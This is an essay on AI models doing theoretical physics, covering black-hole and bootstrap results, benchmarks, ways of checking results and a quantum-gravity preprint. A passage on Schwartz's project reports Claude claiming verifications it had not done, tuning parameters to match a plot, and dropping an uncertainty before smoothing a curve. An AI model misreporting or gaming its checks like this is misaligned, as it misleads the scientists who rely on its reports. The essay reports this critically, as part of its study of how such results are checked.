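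The chief editor's comment beneath 张's report comes to much the same view as von Hippel. It describes the result as a frontier calculation within a framework that humans had already proposed, and AI as a strong partner that does not yet pose new questions. (The comment also says that the old record had stood for twelve years. It had stood for three. Twelve years is how long Dixon's team took to get from three loops to eight.)

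The eight-loop record was in one way more inventive than its successor. In *An eight loop amplitude via antipodal duality*, Dixon and Liu (2023) used the bootstrap but also started from a different quantity, a three-particle form factor that physicists had recently computed to eight loops, and converted it into the amplitude. The conversion relies on antipodal duality, which no one had predicted before Dixon and three other physicists noticed it in 2021. If both quantities are written as long strings of symbols, then under certain conditions reading each string in one backwards gives the other.

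Antipodal duality is a discovery in the strict sense, because nobody had suspected the relation and Dixon and Liu could then use it. But it also depended on calculation, since physicists needed both answers to several loops before anyone could see that one was the reverse of the other. A machine that only followed known methods could produce many such answers, but someone would still have to examine them with the right suspicion in mind.

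### An equality without a proof

Giorgio Parisi, an Italian theorist who shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on disorder, has worked on jamming. Jamming happens when loose grains, packed more and more tightly, suddenly lock together and stop flowing, like coffee beans in a vacuum pack. For about twelve years, physicists had seen in their numerical results that two quantities in the theory were equal, but they had no proof until Claude helped to find one. Dumé (2026), in *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam*, reported the work in the magazine Physics World in August, three months before the black-hole results.

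A well-known relation in the theory of jamming shows how convincing numerical evidence can be without a proof. The number θ describes how rare very weak contacts between grains are, and γ describes how common very narrow gaps are. In an idealised version of the theory, with infinitely many dimensions of space, θ is about 0.42311 and γ is about 0.41269. The value of 1/(2 + θ) is also about 0.41269. Few physicists would put that down to chance. Still, an agreement to five decimal places could break down at the tenth, and it doesn't explain why the two numbers should be related.

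Running a computer for longer would not have produced a proof in the Parisi case, only more decimal places. The case therefore differs from the nine-loop calculation, where the method was known and someone only had to carry it out, and from Claude's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which translated an existing proof.

The proof is not obviously a discovery in the strict sense either. Parisi and his colleagues already had the question, and everyone expected the answer to be yes. The proof would add a method to the field only if its central step also works on other problems. Claude was helping a Nobel laureate who had known the problem for years, so the proof is weak evidence of what Claude would have found alone.

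### Problems that suit Claude

*Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026), a guest post for Anthropic, describes how Schwartz reversed his approach after his supervised project. He stopped fighting Claude and let it look for problems that suited it, starting with the methods and then looking for questions.

The idea makes sense because a language model is trained on literature from every field, while most scientists know only one or two fields. Similar mathematics often turns up in distant subjects under different names. Particle physicists, for example, have spent decades developing ways to evaluate the integrals behind their diagrams. Statisticians also work with integrals, called Bayesian evidence, which measure how well a model predicted the data, averaged over the possible values of its unknown parameters.

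Suppose a coin lands heads in seven of ten tosses. If its bias p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the evidence is the integral of 120p⁷(1 − p)³ over that range, which is exactly 1/11, or about 0.091. For a coin known to be fair, the evidence is 120/1024, or about 0.117, so the data slightly favour the fair coin. Models of evolution or ecology lead to much bigger integrals, which scientists usually estimate by random sampling. But the integrands are still made of polynomials raised to powers, as are those for particle physicists' diagrams when written in a suitable form, so the physicists' methods can give statisticians an exact fraction.

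Schwartz and Claude collected programs for such work in a toolkit called BootLoops. Schwartz (2026) writes in *BootLoops* that "no single ingredient of the methods in BootLoops is new". Its contribution is to put working versions of these methods in one place where a language model can use them. A human sets the targets and the standards, Claude plans each calculation and runs the programs, and the programs produce every number. Claude writes any program that is missing, and the particle-physics calculations alone needed about a hundred new ones.

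Some of those programs did more than turn published formulas into code. Existing software could find the points where an integral becomes singular, but Schwartz found none that used those points to construct the bootstrap's starting point, a general answer with unknown coefficients. BootLoops therefore includes two new programs that do this. By the strict definition this is probably a discovery, since it is a method that nobody had and others can use, but it is a minor one.

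Claude found connections to ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. At first these were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable, and Schwartz brought in experts from the fields to steer the work towards questions they cared about. A correct connection could still be of little interest to an expert. For example, if a biologist only wants to know whether one evolutionary tree fits the data much better than another, replacing an estimate of 0.091 with exactly 1/11 doesn't change the answer.

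This suggests that finding a question requires noticing that a method applies and knowing which answers would change what people in the field do. Claude's breadth is a real advantage over any single scientist in noticing where a method applies. In Schwartz's experience, Claude was good at this but needed help judging which answers would matter to the field. The published results also fell short of the ambition, since Schwartz reports finished calculations mainly for particle physics and, for most other fields, describes only what the toolkit could compute.

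Applying a method from one field to another can be a major discovery if it addresses the right question. In 2019, Hartman, Mazáč and Rastelli also connected existing ideas when they found that the modular bootstrap leads to the same equations as a method for packing spheres. The difference is that researchers in both fields had been stuck on those equations for years.

### Where the November results fall

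The result on the Hawking-Page transition is similar in kind to the nine-loop result. The method already existed and had worked once, in 2005, on a closely related theory with only gluons. The 2003 paper had already listed two possible answers. Claude determined which one is right, without changing the question or introducing new concepts.

The best reason to place the Hawking-Page result closer to discovery is that the existing recipe may have had gaps. Physicists had already used the bootstrap on the six-particle amplitude at every loop up to seven, so they knew it worked there, but nobody had completed the Hawking-Page calculation for 𝒩 = 4 super Yang-Mills. If Claude had to invent a way to cancel the infinities in that calculation, and it works for other theories on a sphere at nonzero temperature, that would be a new method.

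Von Hippel's experience is a reason not to assume this. He knew his field well and still wrongly guessed that the next step would need a new technique. The long delay does not prove much either. A calculation can stay unfinished for twenty years because nobody can do it, or because it would take years of tedious work to settle one sign and few physicists can risk their careers on that.

The modular bootstrap result is closer to Parisi's equality. The exact limit is probably the constant that physicists had estimated at about c/9.1. If so, more computing would have given them more digits, but not a proof that no other combination of the same conditions gives a better limit. That proof needed a new argument, and no one could have written instructions in advance for finding it, so the result is more than a known procedure carried further.

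The result can go only so far toward scientific discovery, because physicists had already posed the question, knew roughly what the answer should be, and knew what kind of proof would settle it. They also knew from the connection to sphere packing where to look for ideas. If Claude adapted functions that mathematicians had built for packing spheres, the result is partly a transfer of the BootLoops kind, though to a problem specialists already cared about. If Claude built something new, the argument might help with harder versions of the bootstrap, which also use the spins of the states, in which case it would count as a method in the strict sense.

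AI had already done more than follow recipes in mathematics, so it would be a mistake to discount the result on the assumption that it can't. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that nobody had a recipe for. It was one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. On 4gravitons, von Hippel contrasted the $15 million that OpenAI had spent on it with the roughly $1,000 spent on nine loops, and called nine loops a lot easier. So when the question is fixed and the answer can be checked, AI can supply a missing method, at least for $15 million.

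Neither November result involves anything like the step from Mercury's orbit to a new idea of gravity. The questions they answer date from 2003 and from 2019 or earlier, several years before the first version of Claude. The results therefore neither support nor weaken DeepMind's point about abduction, because answering a given question doesn't show whether a model could have asked it. Schwartz's experiment is more direct evidence, because he let Claude look for questions, and it lacked a sense of which ones mattered to people in the field.

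## Who did the work and how it was checked

Getting a result in theoretical physics involves choosing a problem, planning an approach, calculating, checking the answer and writing it up. The headline that Claude solved two problems could mean that it did all of this or only the calculating. Physicists had posed both problems years before. They had also done much of the planning for the Hawking-Page transition, because the 2003 paper identified the coefficient that would settle the question. The remaining work was to evaluate thousands of terms and control the infinities, as Elia (2026) explains in *Claude resuelve dos problemas abiertos sobre agujeros negros*. For the modular bootstrap, physicists had a good estimate of the answer but no argument that led to it, so Claude probably did more of the planning there.

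According to Reed, Claude worked out almost every piece of the Hawking-Page calculation independently. The pieces it didn't work out alone could still have been essential. In the project that Schwartz described in March, Claude did every calculation, because Schwartz allowed himself only text prompts and never edited a file. But Schwartz spent hours tracing an error in the factorisation formula that would have made the paper wrong, then needed only two sentences to tell Claude what to redo.

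Neither Reed nor EconoTimes gives the number of copies, the running time or the prompts for the November results. Other Claude projects differ widely on all three. Schwartz's took 110 drafts and constant supervision, while the nine-loop calculation started from a one-sentence prompt. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* describes two sessions behind a mathematical result in August, in which Claude tried 650 ideas that failed, then coordinated about 60 subagents. Imperatrice (2026) reports in *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème* that when Fable 5.2 formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, one agent led 999 others with no human directing them. Reed's description places the Hawking-Page result nearer the independent end of this range, but it isn't detailed enough to show whether a person intervened to save the work at some point.

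### Which version of Claude

EconoTimes noticed that the preprint credits only an internal Claude research model, while Anthropic credits Fable 5.2. The most likely reason is that Anthropic was still testing the new models when they solved both problems, and the preprint is dated two days before the launch, when the product had not yet been announced.

However, Anthropic's way of naming its models leaves some doubt. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) writes that the 30-hour work on Fermat's theorem used "an early version" of Fable 5.2. The same post credits the eleven-day attempt in September to an internal research model "roughly comparable" to Fable 5.1. Anthropic has therefore used almost the same phrase as the preprint for a model that it compares to a product but does not say is that product.

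Anyone who wants to repeat the work needs to know which model did it, though the answer doesn't affect whether the physics is right. If the research model was an early Fable 5.2, a physicist can pay for access and try to repeat it. But if it was a stronger system, or had tools that customers lack, a failed attempt with Fable 5.2 would show very little.

### Two checks on the coefficient

The Hawking-Page result depends on the sign of one coefficient, b, which came out negative. An error that doubled or halved b would not change its sign. But b is a sum of many terms, and if some are positive and others negative, an error in only some of them could. Suppose, in the units of the published figure of −1.48, the positive terms add up to 10 and the negative ones to −11.48. If the correct positive total were 15 per cent larger, b would be positive.

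According to EconoTimes, the preprint reports two checks. A physicist tested several known cases, and another Claude calculation reached the same result by a different method.

EconoTimes does not list the known cases, but one natural candidate is the theory with only gluons, which physicists solved in 2005. The physicist would remove the other particles from Claude's calculation and check whether the result matches the published answer. This would expose a wrong factor in the gluon diagrams or a mistake in handling their infinities, but not a mistake in how fermions interact with scalars, because those terms vanish when the particles are removed. Another candidate is the 2004 correction to the Hagedorn temperature. It includes every kind of particle but only two loops, so it cannot test diagrams that first appear at three.

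The second calculation covers this gap because it also calculates the new terms. If one calculation left out a diagram or had a mistyped factor, the other would be unlikely to give the same wrong number. Comparing them would not catch an error they share, such as a wrong starting formula or a misreading of how the 2003 paper defines b.

Suppose each calculation has a one-in-ten chance of containing a slip. If the slips are unrelated, both calculations will be wrong one time in a hundred, and even then they would rarely give the same wrong digits. Suppose there is also a one-in-fifty chance that both start from the same misreading. Their agreement doesn't reduce that chance, so a shared misreading becomes the main worry.

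Different language models make some of the same mistakes. Schwartz had models from OpenAI and Google check Claude's calculations, and he took agreement among all three as a good sign. He still found a few places where all of them had missed the same terms. None of them could correctly apply a standard procedure for removing infinities, which left a stray log(4π) in the formulas. Two copies of Claude probably share more mistakes than models from three companies do.

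Schwartz also found that Claude would claim to have verified things it had not checked. It adjusted parameters until one plot matched. In another, it dropped a source of uncertainty it thought too large and then smoothed the curve. If a model behaves like this, a second calculation is a much weaker check when the copy doing it can see the first answer.

Schwartz was working with Claude Opus 4.5, which is much older than Fable 5.2. A better precedent is the nine-loop calculation, where Claude got the same answer by two methods and Dixon later confirmed it. The negative sign is very probably right, because an error in b would have to be in the terms that the known cases leave out and also affect both methods. A mistake in the starting formula of 𝒩 = 4 super Yang-Mills is unlikely, because the formula has been in the literature for decades.

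### Checking an exact limit

The checks EconoTimes describes concern only the coefficient. The modular bootstrap result needs different checks, which should be easier for outsiders to do. Outsiders could start by comparing Claude's limit with the earlier numerical estimate of about c/9.1. A limit well above that could not be the best possible, because the numerical work had already indicated a tighter one.

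If the proof has the usual form, both the combination of conditions and the matching list of energy levels are much easier to check than to find. For example, the simple argument for a bound near c/6 depends on the identity (y + a)(y − a − 3) = y² − 3y − a² − 3a. Anyone can confirm this by multiplying out the brackets, but choosing that combination took some insight.

A sceptic can test the list by adding up its partition function at β = 3 and at 4π²/β ≈ 13.16, then comparing the totals. A single mismatch shows that the list is wrong. Agreement at many temperatures does not prove it right, but a wrong list would be unlikely to pass. There is no comparable check for the thousands of terms that go into b, because the final number would look just as plausible if one of them were wrong.

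### What a computer can verify

Mathematicians have a stronger check in formal proof, because the small program that tests each step doesn't get tired at line 13 million.

The August result shows that a mathematical claim can be checked in several ways. According to Anthropic (2026), an employee asked Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was then still unproved. It predicts that all the non-trivial points where a certain function equals zero lie on a single line. Claude failed to prove it, but raised the minimum share of these points known to lie on the line from 41.6 per cent to 67.2 per cent. Two mathematicians at Anthropic, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied and validated the paper. According to Channel Insider, the company also shared it with two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, and Claude produced a version that Lean could verify.

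A person still has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. Suppose someone formalising Fermat's theorem accidentally required n to be greater than 2 and less than 3. No whole number meets both conditions, so the theorem would apply to no numbers, and the program would accept a one-line proof. But reading a statement is far less work than reading 13 million lines of proof.

Theoretical physics mostly lacks this kind of check. Hugging Face's *physics-intern*, which describes an autonomous agent for physics, gives this as one reason the subject is hard for AI. The agent has no experiment to reveal its errors, at least at first, and the field is not formalised enough to rely on systems like Lean.

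The modular bootstrap result is a better candidate for formal proof than the coefficient b, because its limit follows from precise conditions on a sum. For b, a computer could verify that Claude added up the terms correctly, but someone would first have to state precisely why those terms, with their infinities removed in that way, describe the theory. Physicists judge this from experience and by comparison with other calculations. Mathematicians have not yet constructed 𝒩 = 4 super Yang-Mills rigorously, so a formal proof lacks a complete starting point.

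### Fifty unpublished problems

If physics has to rely on people to check results, it matters how reliable those people are. Some unexpected evidence comes from *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI in physics generally that was finished in October, before the November results. It contains 50 research problems with unpublished answers. One of the coordinators was Suvrat Raju, of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru. Kagan-Kans reports that Raju had earlier given an AI model a problem that he had solved but never published. The model got it wrong but did better than he expected, and he decided to repeat the test properly.

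The organisers asked experts for the hardest problems they could provide. Each problem had to be related to current research and have a known answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. Some contributors took a result from their notes, but more often contributors changed a problem from one of their recent papers so that the old answer no longer applied. The organisers kept problems that AI could solve, because they wanted a representative set. They describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which someone extends an existing result with known techniques. A leading expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less without AI.

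In one problem, the solver has to calculate the Page time of a particular black hole, the moment after which its radiation starts to carry information back out. A published paper had solved a similar case in five dimensions of space and time, but this problem is set in four. The solver has to find that paper, adapt its equations and solve them numerically near points where they diverge. Raju, who had co-written the paper, needed about a day. The organisers estimate that other experts would once have needed several days.

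The organisers turned formulas into numbers because one formula can be written in many equivalent ways, and an AI judge might compare them incorrectly. Each agent got one prompt per problem, no hints and usually up to eight hours. It could run code, and the organisers tested it once with web search and once without.

| Agent | Correct with web search | Correct without | Cost per problem with web search |
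|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 | $6.23 at list prices |

No agent solved the remaining problem, which gives a curve and asks for an equation that produces it. The solution involves some play on the question's wording. On the Page-time problem, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them, much as Claude had carried over a formula from a different system in Schwartz's project.

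Web search made little difference, and the organisers conclude that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. This is a problem for anyone who tests an AI calculation against known cases, because the model may have memorised the answers. A physicist who runs the test, as EconoTimes says happened with b, can at least check that the calculation actually produces the known answer.

The scores are somewhat uncertain because each agent ran only once in each setting and some experts had used AI to prepare their own solutions. They also measure only calculation. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a November benchmark, covers the other stages of research too. In each of its 56 tasks, which 42 physicists built from their own research, an agent has to review the literature, plan, do the work and write a manuscript. No configuration passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts, or 27 per cent. The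 reviewers blamed the failures mainly on a lack of rigour in reasoning and limited expert intuition, and less on gaps in knowledge. For the Hawking-Page transition, the physicists of 2003 had already done much of the work that calls for such intuition.

### When the answer key is wrong

GPT-6 Astra's score of 49 is a revised one. According to Kagan-Kans, it first scored nearly 90 per cent. The organisers then gave it the human solutions and asked it to find its mistakes, but Astra argued that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The organisers consulted the experts, who found subtle errors in their own work. Once the experts had corrected them, Astra's answers were right in every case.

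If "nearly 90 per cent" means 44 or 45 problems, four or five of the 50 expert solutions were wrong. Specialists had chosen the problems themselves, in their own fields, for a test in which other people would rely on the answers. The true number of wrong solutions could be slightly higher. Disagreements with Astra prompted the second look, so an error that an expert and Astra both made would have counted as a correct answer.

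One of the wrong solutions came from Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin. He now puts one of his old papers through Astra every day to look for missed errors. "Pretty much every paper that I send it, it has something to say," he told Kagan-Kans. That could mean a misprint or a wrong conclusion, and Karch gives no breakdown. Most of the errors are probably small, or other physicists would have found them, but he and his co-authors had considered these papers finished.

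A physicist's check makes an error in a preprint less likely, but by less than readers might assume. A check can also make a correct result look wrong, because the known case that disagrees with Claude's calculation may itself be wrong. In TheoPhysEval, mistakes came to light when two sources that tend to make different mistakes disagreed and someone found out which was right. Experts lose factors in long calculations, while the weaker models used formulas where they did not apply. A person and a machine working separately will therefore catch more mistakes than two people or two copies of Claude.

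Human experts had the final say in that test, since the score changed only after they accepted Astra's corrections. They could judge the corrections fairly easily because someone had pointed to a specific step. Finding the faulty step in a calculation with thousands of terms is much harder, and physicists will probably need AI for it.

### Who benefits

Anthropic chose which results to announce and described how its own model got them, just before a planned sale of shares. On 2 November it amended its filing to propose a Nasdaq listing, with no price or date yet, according to EconoTimes. The planned sale gives the company a reason to overstate Claude's independence and to keep quiet about problems Claude failed to solve. It has less reason to publish a wrong sign for b, because any specialist who repeated the calculation could expose the mistake. The account of who did what therefore calls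 for more caution than the physics.

Much of the detailed testimony about Claude in physics also appears on Anthropic's site, in guest posts by Schwartz and by von Hippel, whom the company paid. Neither writer simply praised Claude, and Schwartz's post lists things it was bad at, including "honest verification". But Anthropic decides whom to invite, and it is less likely to invite a physicist who tried Claude for a month and gave up.

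Other companies have interests here too. OpenAI gives Karch a free high-tier ChatGPT subscription, and he praises an OpenAI model. But his evidence consists mostly of admissions of his own errors, which makes it more credible than the free subscription suggests. Praneeth Netrapalli, one of TheoPhysEval's two coordinators, works at Google DeepMind, whose parent company makes Gemini. Gemini came third, so the benchmark does not look like an attempt to promote it.

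### Confirmation from outside

Both November results were still awaiting full independent review when Elia wrote about them on 21 November. The second calculation of b is a real check, but Claude did it. EconoTimes does not name the physicist who tested the known cases or say whether that person works for Anthropic. Confirmation by an outside specialist, such as Dixon gave for the nine-loop result, would be stronger evidence.

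A specialist with the preprint could test the modular bootstrap limit against existing numerical work. Checking b would require repeating the three-loop calculation. If that costs about as much as the nine-loop calculation did, a university group could use a rival company's model to repeat it, without giving the model Claude's answer.

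## Whether these results bring a theory of quantum gravity closer

The sign of one coefficient and the limit of one method are small things next to a theory of quantum gravity. But an optimist can argue that enough small results will add up to the theory:

1. Quantum gravity contains many well-defined problems.
2. AI now solves well-defined problems.
3. Solving enough of them will reveal the theory, or at least fix which candidate is right.

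Headlines about AI "solving" quantum gravity need something like this argument, even when nobody spells it out.

### The supply of problems

AI had already helped to solve a problem in this field before Claude's two. If gravity is a quantum force, particles called gravitons should carry it, as photons carry light. Physicists had long assumed that one class of graviton interactions never happens. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026), published in March, presents a preprint by Alfredo Guevara, Alexandru Lupsasca and others, who used GPT-5.2 Pro to help show that these interactions can occur when the particles' motion meets certain conditions. The team had already done similar work on gluons. According to the AI newsletter Latent Space, they gave ChatGPT a simple prompt to repeat that research for gravitons, and it produced 110 pages in about a day.

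AI can solve some well-defined problems in quantum gravity, but the questions people most want answered aren't well defined. One example is the "problem of time". In ordinary quantum mechanics, an operator called the Hamiltonian determines how a state changes. If physicists apply the usual quantum rules to general relativity, one of the resulting conditions is that the Hamiltonian gives zero for every permitted state. Read literally, this means that nothing ever changes. Physicists don't agree on how to interpret this or on what an answer would look like, so the problem isn't yet defined well enough to give to an AI.

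Kagan-Kans likewise says that the biggest questions in physics as a whole are still too vague for anyone to tell how soon AI will be useful. Suvrat Raju, who helped run the benchmark of 50 unpublished problems, told him, "We've kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do."

Vague questions sometimes become precise, but this can take decades. In the 1970s Hawking asked whether a black hole destroys information about what fell into it. In 1993 Page made the question more precise by asking whether the entropy of the black hole's radiation keeps rising as the black hole evaporates, or eventually starts to fall. In 2019 physicists calculated that it falls in simplified models. That was more than forty years after Hawking asked his question, and physicists had spent much of that time working out what to calculate.

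The claim that AI now solves well-defined problems is the safest of the three, because the evidence for it goes beyond the successes that companies choose to announce. Leading models solved about 60 per cent of the problems on Raju's benchmark in September, Kagan-Kans reports, and GPT-6 Astra had reached its near-perfect score by the time the set was complete. But quantum gravity also has well-defined problems that experts have worked on for years rather than a day.

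### From solved problems to a theory

Physicists have found theories by accident while solving narrower problems. String theory, now the best-known candidate for a theory of quantum gravity, grew out of a formula that Gabriele Veneziano wrote down in 1968 to describe how particles scatter through the strong nuclear force. Others noticed that the formula describes vibrating strings, and by 1974 physicists had realised that one of the vibrations behaves like a graviton.

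*On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity* describes how this can happen with scattering amplitudes. A similarity between the amplitudes of two theories can uncover a hidden connection, and a more efficient way to calculate them can give insight into the geometry of spacetime. If AI can produce hundreds of such answers, there will be more similarities to find. Somebody has to notice them and see why they matter, but language models are well suited to comparing results across a huge literature.

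This supports the hope that solved problems will suggest a candidate theory, but it gives much less support to the hope that they will determine which candidate is right. String theorists once hoped that mathematical consistency would allow only one possible universe. Instead they found a huge number of apparent solutions, often estimated at 10⁵⁰⁰, and they don't know whether any of them describes our universe.

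Claude's November results also concern anti-de Sitter space. The expansion of our own universe is speeding up, and holography works far less well for a universe like that. Physicists may still learn something general from the results, as they often do from simplified models, but someone has to show separately that it applies to our universe.

### What experiments have to settle

Farmer criticizes this weakness in the article of 20 November, which is about AI in physics generally. A valid proof settles a mathematical question whatever the universe is like, but a physical theory has to agree with observation. Mathematicians can describe spaces with any number of dimensions, and a consistent theory may describe a universe other than ours.

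Farmer's example is general relativity. The theory matched a figure for Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known for decades, so this success was a "postdiction". Physicists wanted a prediction of something nobody had measured. The theory also predicted that starlight passing the Sun should bend by twice as much as a Newtonian estimate gives, and Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues tested this during the eclipse of 1919.

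Physicists already have theories of quantum gravity that could undergo such a test. Farmer names string theory and loop quantum gravity, in which space itself comes in discrete pieces. No experiment has yet shown which of them, if either, is right. An AI could propose another candidate, perhaps a better one, but it too would have to wait for an experiment to test it.

This argument challenges only the third premise, and only the half about determining which theory is right. It also applies as much to people as to AI, as Farmer partly admits by adding that "neither will a theorist with a pencil" settle a question about nature. If it shows that Claude can't solve quantum gravity, it also shows that Einstein couldn't have done so without observations. It doesn't address whether an AI could come up with the right theory before anyone can test it, which would be an extraordinary achievement even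 if nobody could yet call it a solution. Farmer expects a person to supply the new idea and AI to check it for consistency, but gives no reason why the work must stay divided that way.

A second reply is that theory can show experimenters where to look. Quantum effects of gravity should become strong at energies around 10¹⁵ times those of the Large Hadron Collider, which puts a direct test out of reach. But physicists have proposed laboratory tests of whether gravity is quantum, such as checking whether two tiny masses can become entangled through their gravity alone. If AI makes it easier to work out what each candidate theory predicts for experiments like that, it will help with the part that Farmer says is missing, though the experiments would still take years.

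### The paper of 25 November

Five days after Farmer's article, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford University, posted a new candidate theory in an 83-page preprint, *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026). He credited GPT-6 Astra with help on several calculations and proofs. He also works on OpenAI's reasoning team, according to *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* (Faisal, 2026).

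The usual way to make gravity quantum is to choose a fixed spacetime and treat gravity as small ripples on it. This leads to infinities that physicists cannot remove with a finite number of measured constants. Chandrasekaran avoids choosing a spacetime. He starts with a causal diamond, which is the region enclosed by two surfaces of light, one spreading out from an event and the other closing in on a later event.

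Einstein's equations restrict what can happen on those surfaces. These restrictions, called constraints, cause the problem of time, but they are unusually easy to solve on surfaces made of light rays. Once they are solved, the remaining free data are the two polarisations of gravitational waves along each ray and some information at the corner where the surfaces meet. Chandrasekaran applies the standard quantum rule to this data. For each variable q and its partner p, the products qp and pq now differ by iħ, where ħ is Planck's constant and i is the square root of −1. To build a larger spacetime, he joins neighbouring diamonds by summing over every possible state on the boundary they share.

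He claims that each of these sums is finite. As a check, he calculates the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons and gets a finite answer, although expanding in the strength of gravity first gives an infinite one. A simple integral shows how the order of the steps can produce an infinity. The integral of 1/((1 + x)(1 + gx)) from zero to infinity is about 4.65 when g = 0.01, but if we expand in powers of g before integrating, the first term is the integral of 1/(1 + x), which is infinite.

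Chandrasekaran then argues that a diamond of limited size has only a finite number of independent states. Gravitational waves focus light rays, which changes how far the rays travel before they reach the corner, so a limit on that distance also limits the waves. He also derives the Bekenstein-Hawking formula, in which a black hole's entropy is proportional to the area of its horizon, along with a small correction proportional to the logarithm of the entropy. The correction's coefficient, 106/45, matches one that the physicist Ashoke Sen found by another method. For a black hole with an entropy of a million, the correction is about 33. He recovers Einstein's equations at low energies, with a first quantum correction.

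If all of this held up, it would be far more important than Claude's two results, but it would still be incomplete. iMagazine's *Nie, fizycy nie ogłosili właśnie teorii wszystkiego* (2026) ("No, physicists have not just announced a theory of everything") points out that the four-dimensional theory describes empty space, without electrons or light. Adding them could change whether the theory works. In 1974 Gerard 't Hooft and Martinus Veltman found that, in the usual approach, gravity alone gives finite answers at one loop but gravity with a simple matter field does not.

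Most of this caution disappeared in the first two days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, shared the paper. On 27 November the headline of 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra冲刺大一统理论，比黎曼猜想更震撼！奥特曼力转* (2026) called it more stunning than the Riemann hypothesis, though the article itself covered the critics at length. In Spain, Qué!'s *Un investigador de OpenAI dice haber unificado la física cuántica* (2026) reported that an OpenAI researcher claimed to have unified quantum physics and relativity. Imperatrice (2026), in *Einstein, mécanique quantique et trous noirs*, more soberly presented the paper as a new attempt at unification.

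### Oppenheim's objections

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, replied within a day in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (Oppenheim, 2026). He calls Chandrasekaran a serious physicist but says the paper "doesn't even come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity".

His broadest objection is to canonical quantisation, the practice of taking a classical theory and turning its variables into quantum operators. He says this is backwards, since the quantum theory is supposed to be the deeper one: "Nature never quantised a classical theory." Physicists tried it on the spacetime metric, and the programme stalled in the 1980s. Taken alone, this objection is too strong, because physicists arrived at the quantum theory of light in much the same way, and that theory works very well. The method can produce a correct theory but doesn't guarantee one, so each use of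 it has to be judged on its details.

One such detail is operator ordering. In classical physics q²p² is a single quantity, but in quantum mechanics someone has to choose an order. Two reasonable choices, qp²q and the average of q²p² and p²q², differ by ħ², so they give the same classical theory but different quantum ones. Here the difference is a constant, which only shifts the energy. In more complicated expressions it varies from place to place and acts like an extra force. Chandrasekaran uses Weyl ordering, which averages over all the possible orders and in this example is halfway between the two choices. This respectable convention gives a definite theory if everything else works, but nothing in classical gravity singles it out, so Oppenheim's point still holds.

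The classical limit raises a more serious problem. A quantum theory of gravity has to turn back into general relativity for large objects, and Oppenheim says that whether it does has long been the main open problem even in loop quantum gravity. Chandrasekaran argues that his quantum equations become the classical ones when ħ is small. Oppenheim objects that this argument relies on a Hamiltonian operator that the paper never constructs. Chandrasekaran does give a recipe for it, which is to apply Weyl ordering to the classical Hamiltonian. For a system with a few variables, that is normally enough, and the classical limit follows almost automatically. But a gravitational field has infinitely many variables, so the recipe can easily give an infinite or meaningless result, and the hard part is to show that it doesn't.

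Much the same applies to the claim that every sum is finite. If the squares of the numbers in each of two lists add up to 1, then multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the sizes of the products gives at most 1. Chandrasekaran applies this to the amplitudes on either side of a boundary, whose squares are probabilities. The reasoning is correct in any quantum theory where probabilities keep adding up to 1 as time passes, but it is uncertain whether quantum gravity has such a time evolution.

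Chandrasekaran also solves the constraints before he applies the quantum rules. Oppenheim thinks the classical part looks sound, and the approach avoids much of the problem of time. But the constraints can be solved in more than one way, and Oppenheim expects the quantum theory to depend on the choice. He also sees good reasons to expect a different theory if physicists apply the quantum rules first and impose the constraints afterwards, and says the paper doesn't include a check of this.

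The two physicists disagree about diffeomorphism invariance, the central symmetry of general relativity, which requires that the physics not depend on how anyone labels the points of spacetime. Oppenheim says that the paper imposes the symmetry as an axiom without showing that the axioms are consistent or that any theory satisfies them. Chandrasekaran says in his introduction that an appendix shows that his version of gravity satisfies the axioms. A specialist will need to work through the appendix line by line to settle this.

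The outcome matters because Chandrasekaran uses this symmetry to argue that a diamond has finitely many states, and his entropy calculation builds on that. Oppenheim also finds the argument circular because it assumes that a certain sum over states, the trace, is finite, which he says is what the argument was meant to show. The paper gets the entropy from an older technique that treats a change of speed as a rotation through an imaginary angle, rather than by counting a black hole's microscopic states one by one, as Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa did in 1996 for a special kind of black hole in string theory.

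The match with Sen's 106/45, apparently the best evidence for the paper, is weaker than it looks. Sen's coefficient comes from long-wavelength ripples around the black hole, which general relativity already describes, so any theory that reduces to general relativity at low energies should reproduce it. A mismatch would have been fatal, but the match is little evidence about very short distances, where a new theory is needed. Sen's number had also been in print for more than a decade, which makes the match a postdiction in Farmer's sense, and over months of work with an AI model a calculation could easily drift towards a known answer.

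### How far to trust the critics

Oppenheim also asked a group of Claude agents to list the known obstacles to canonical quantisation and check the paper against each. They listed 21. By their count, the paper solves one minor obstacle, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and doesn't mention the other seven. He admits he has not checked every detail.

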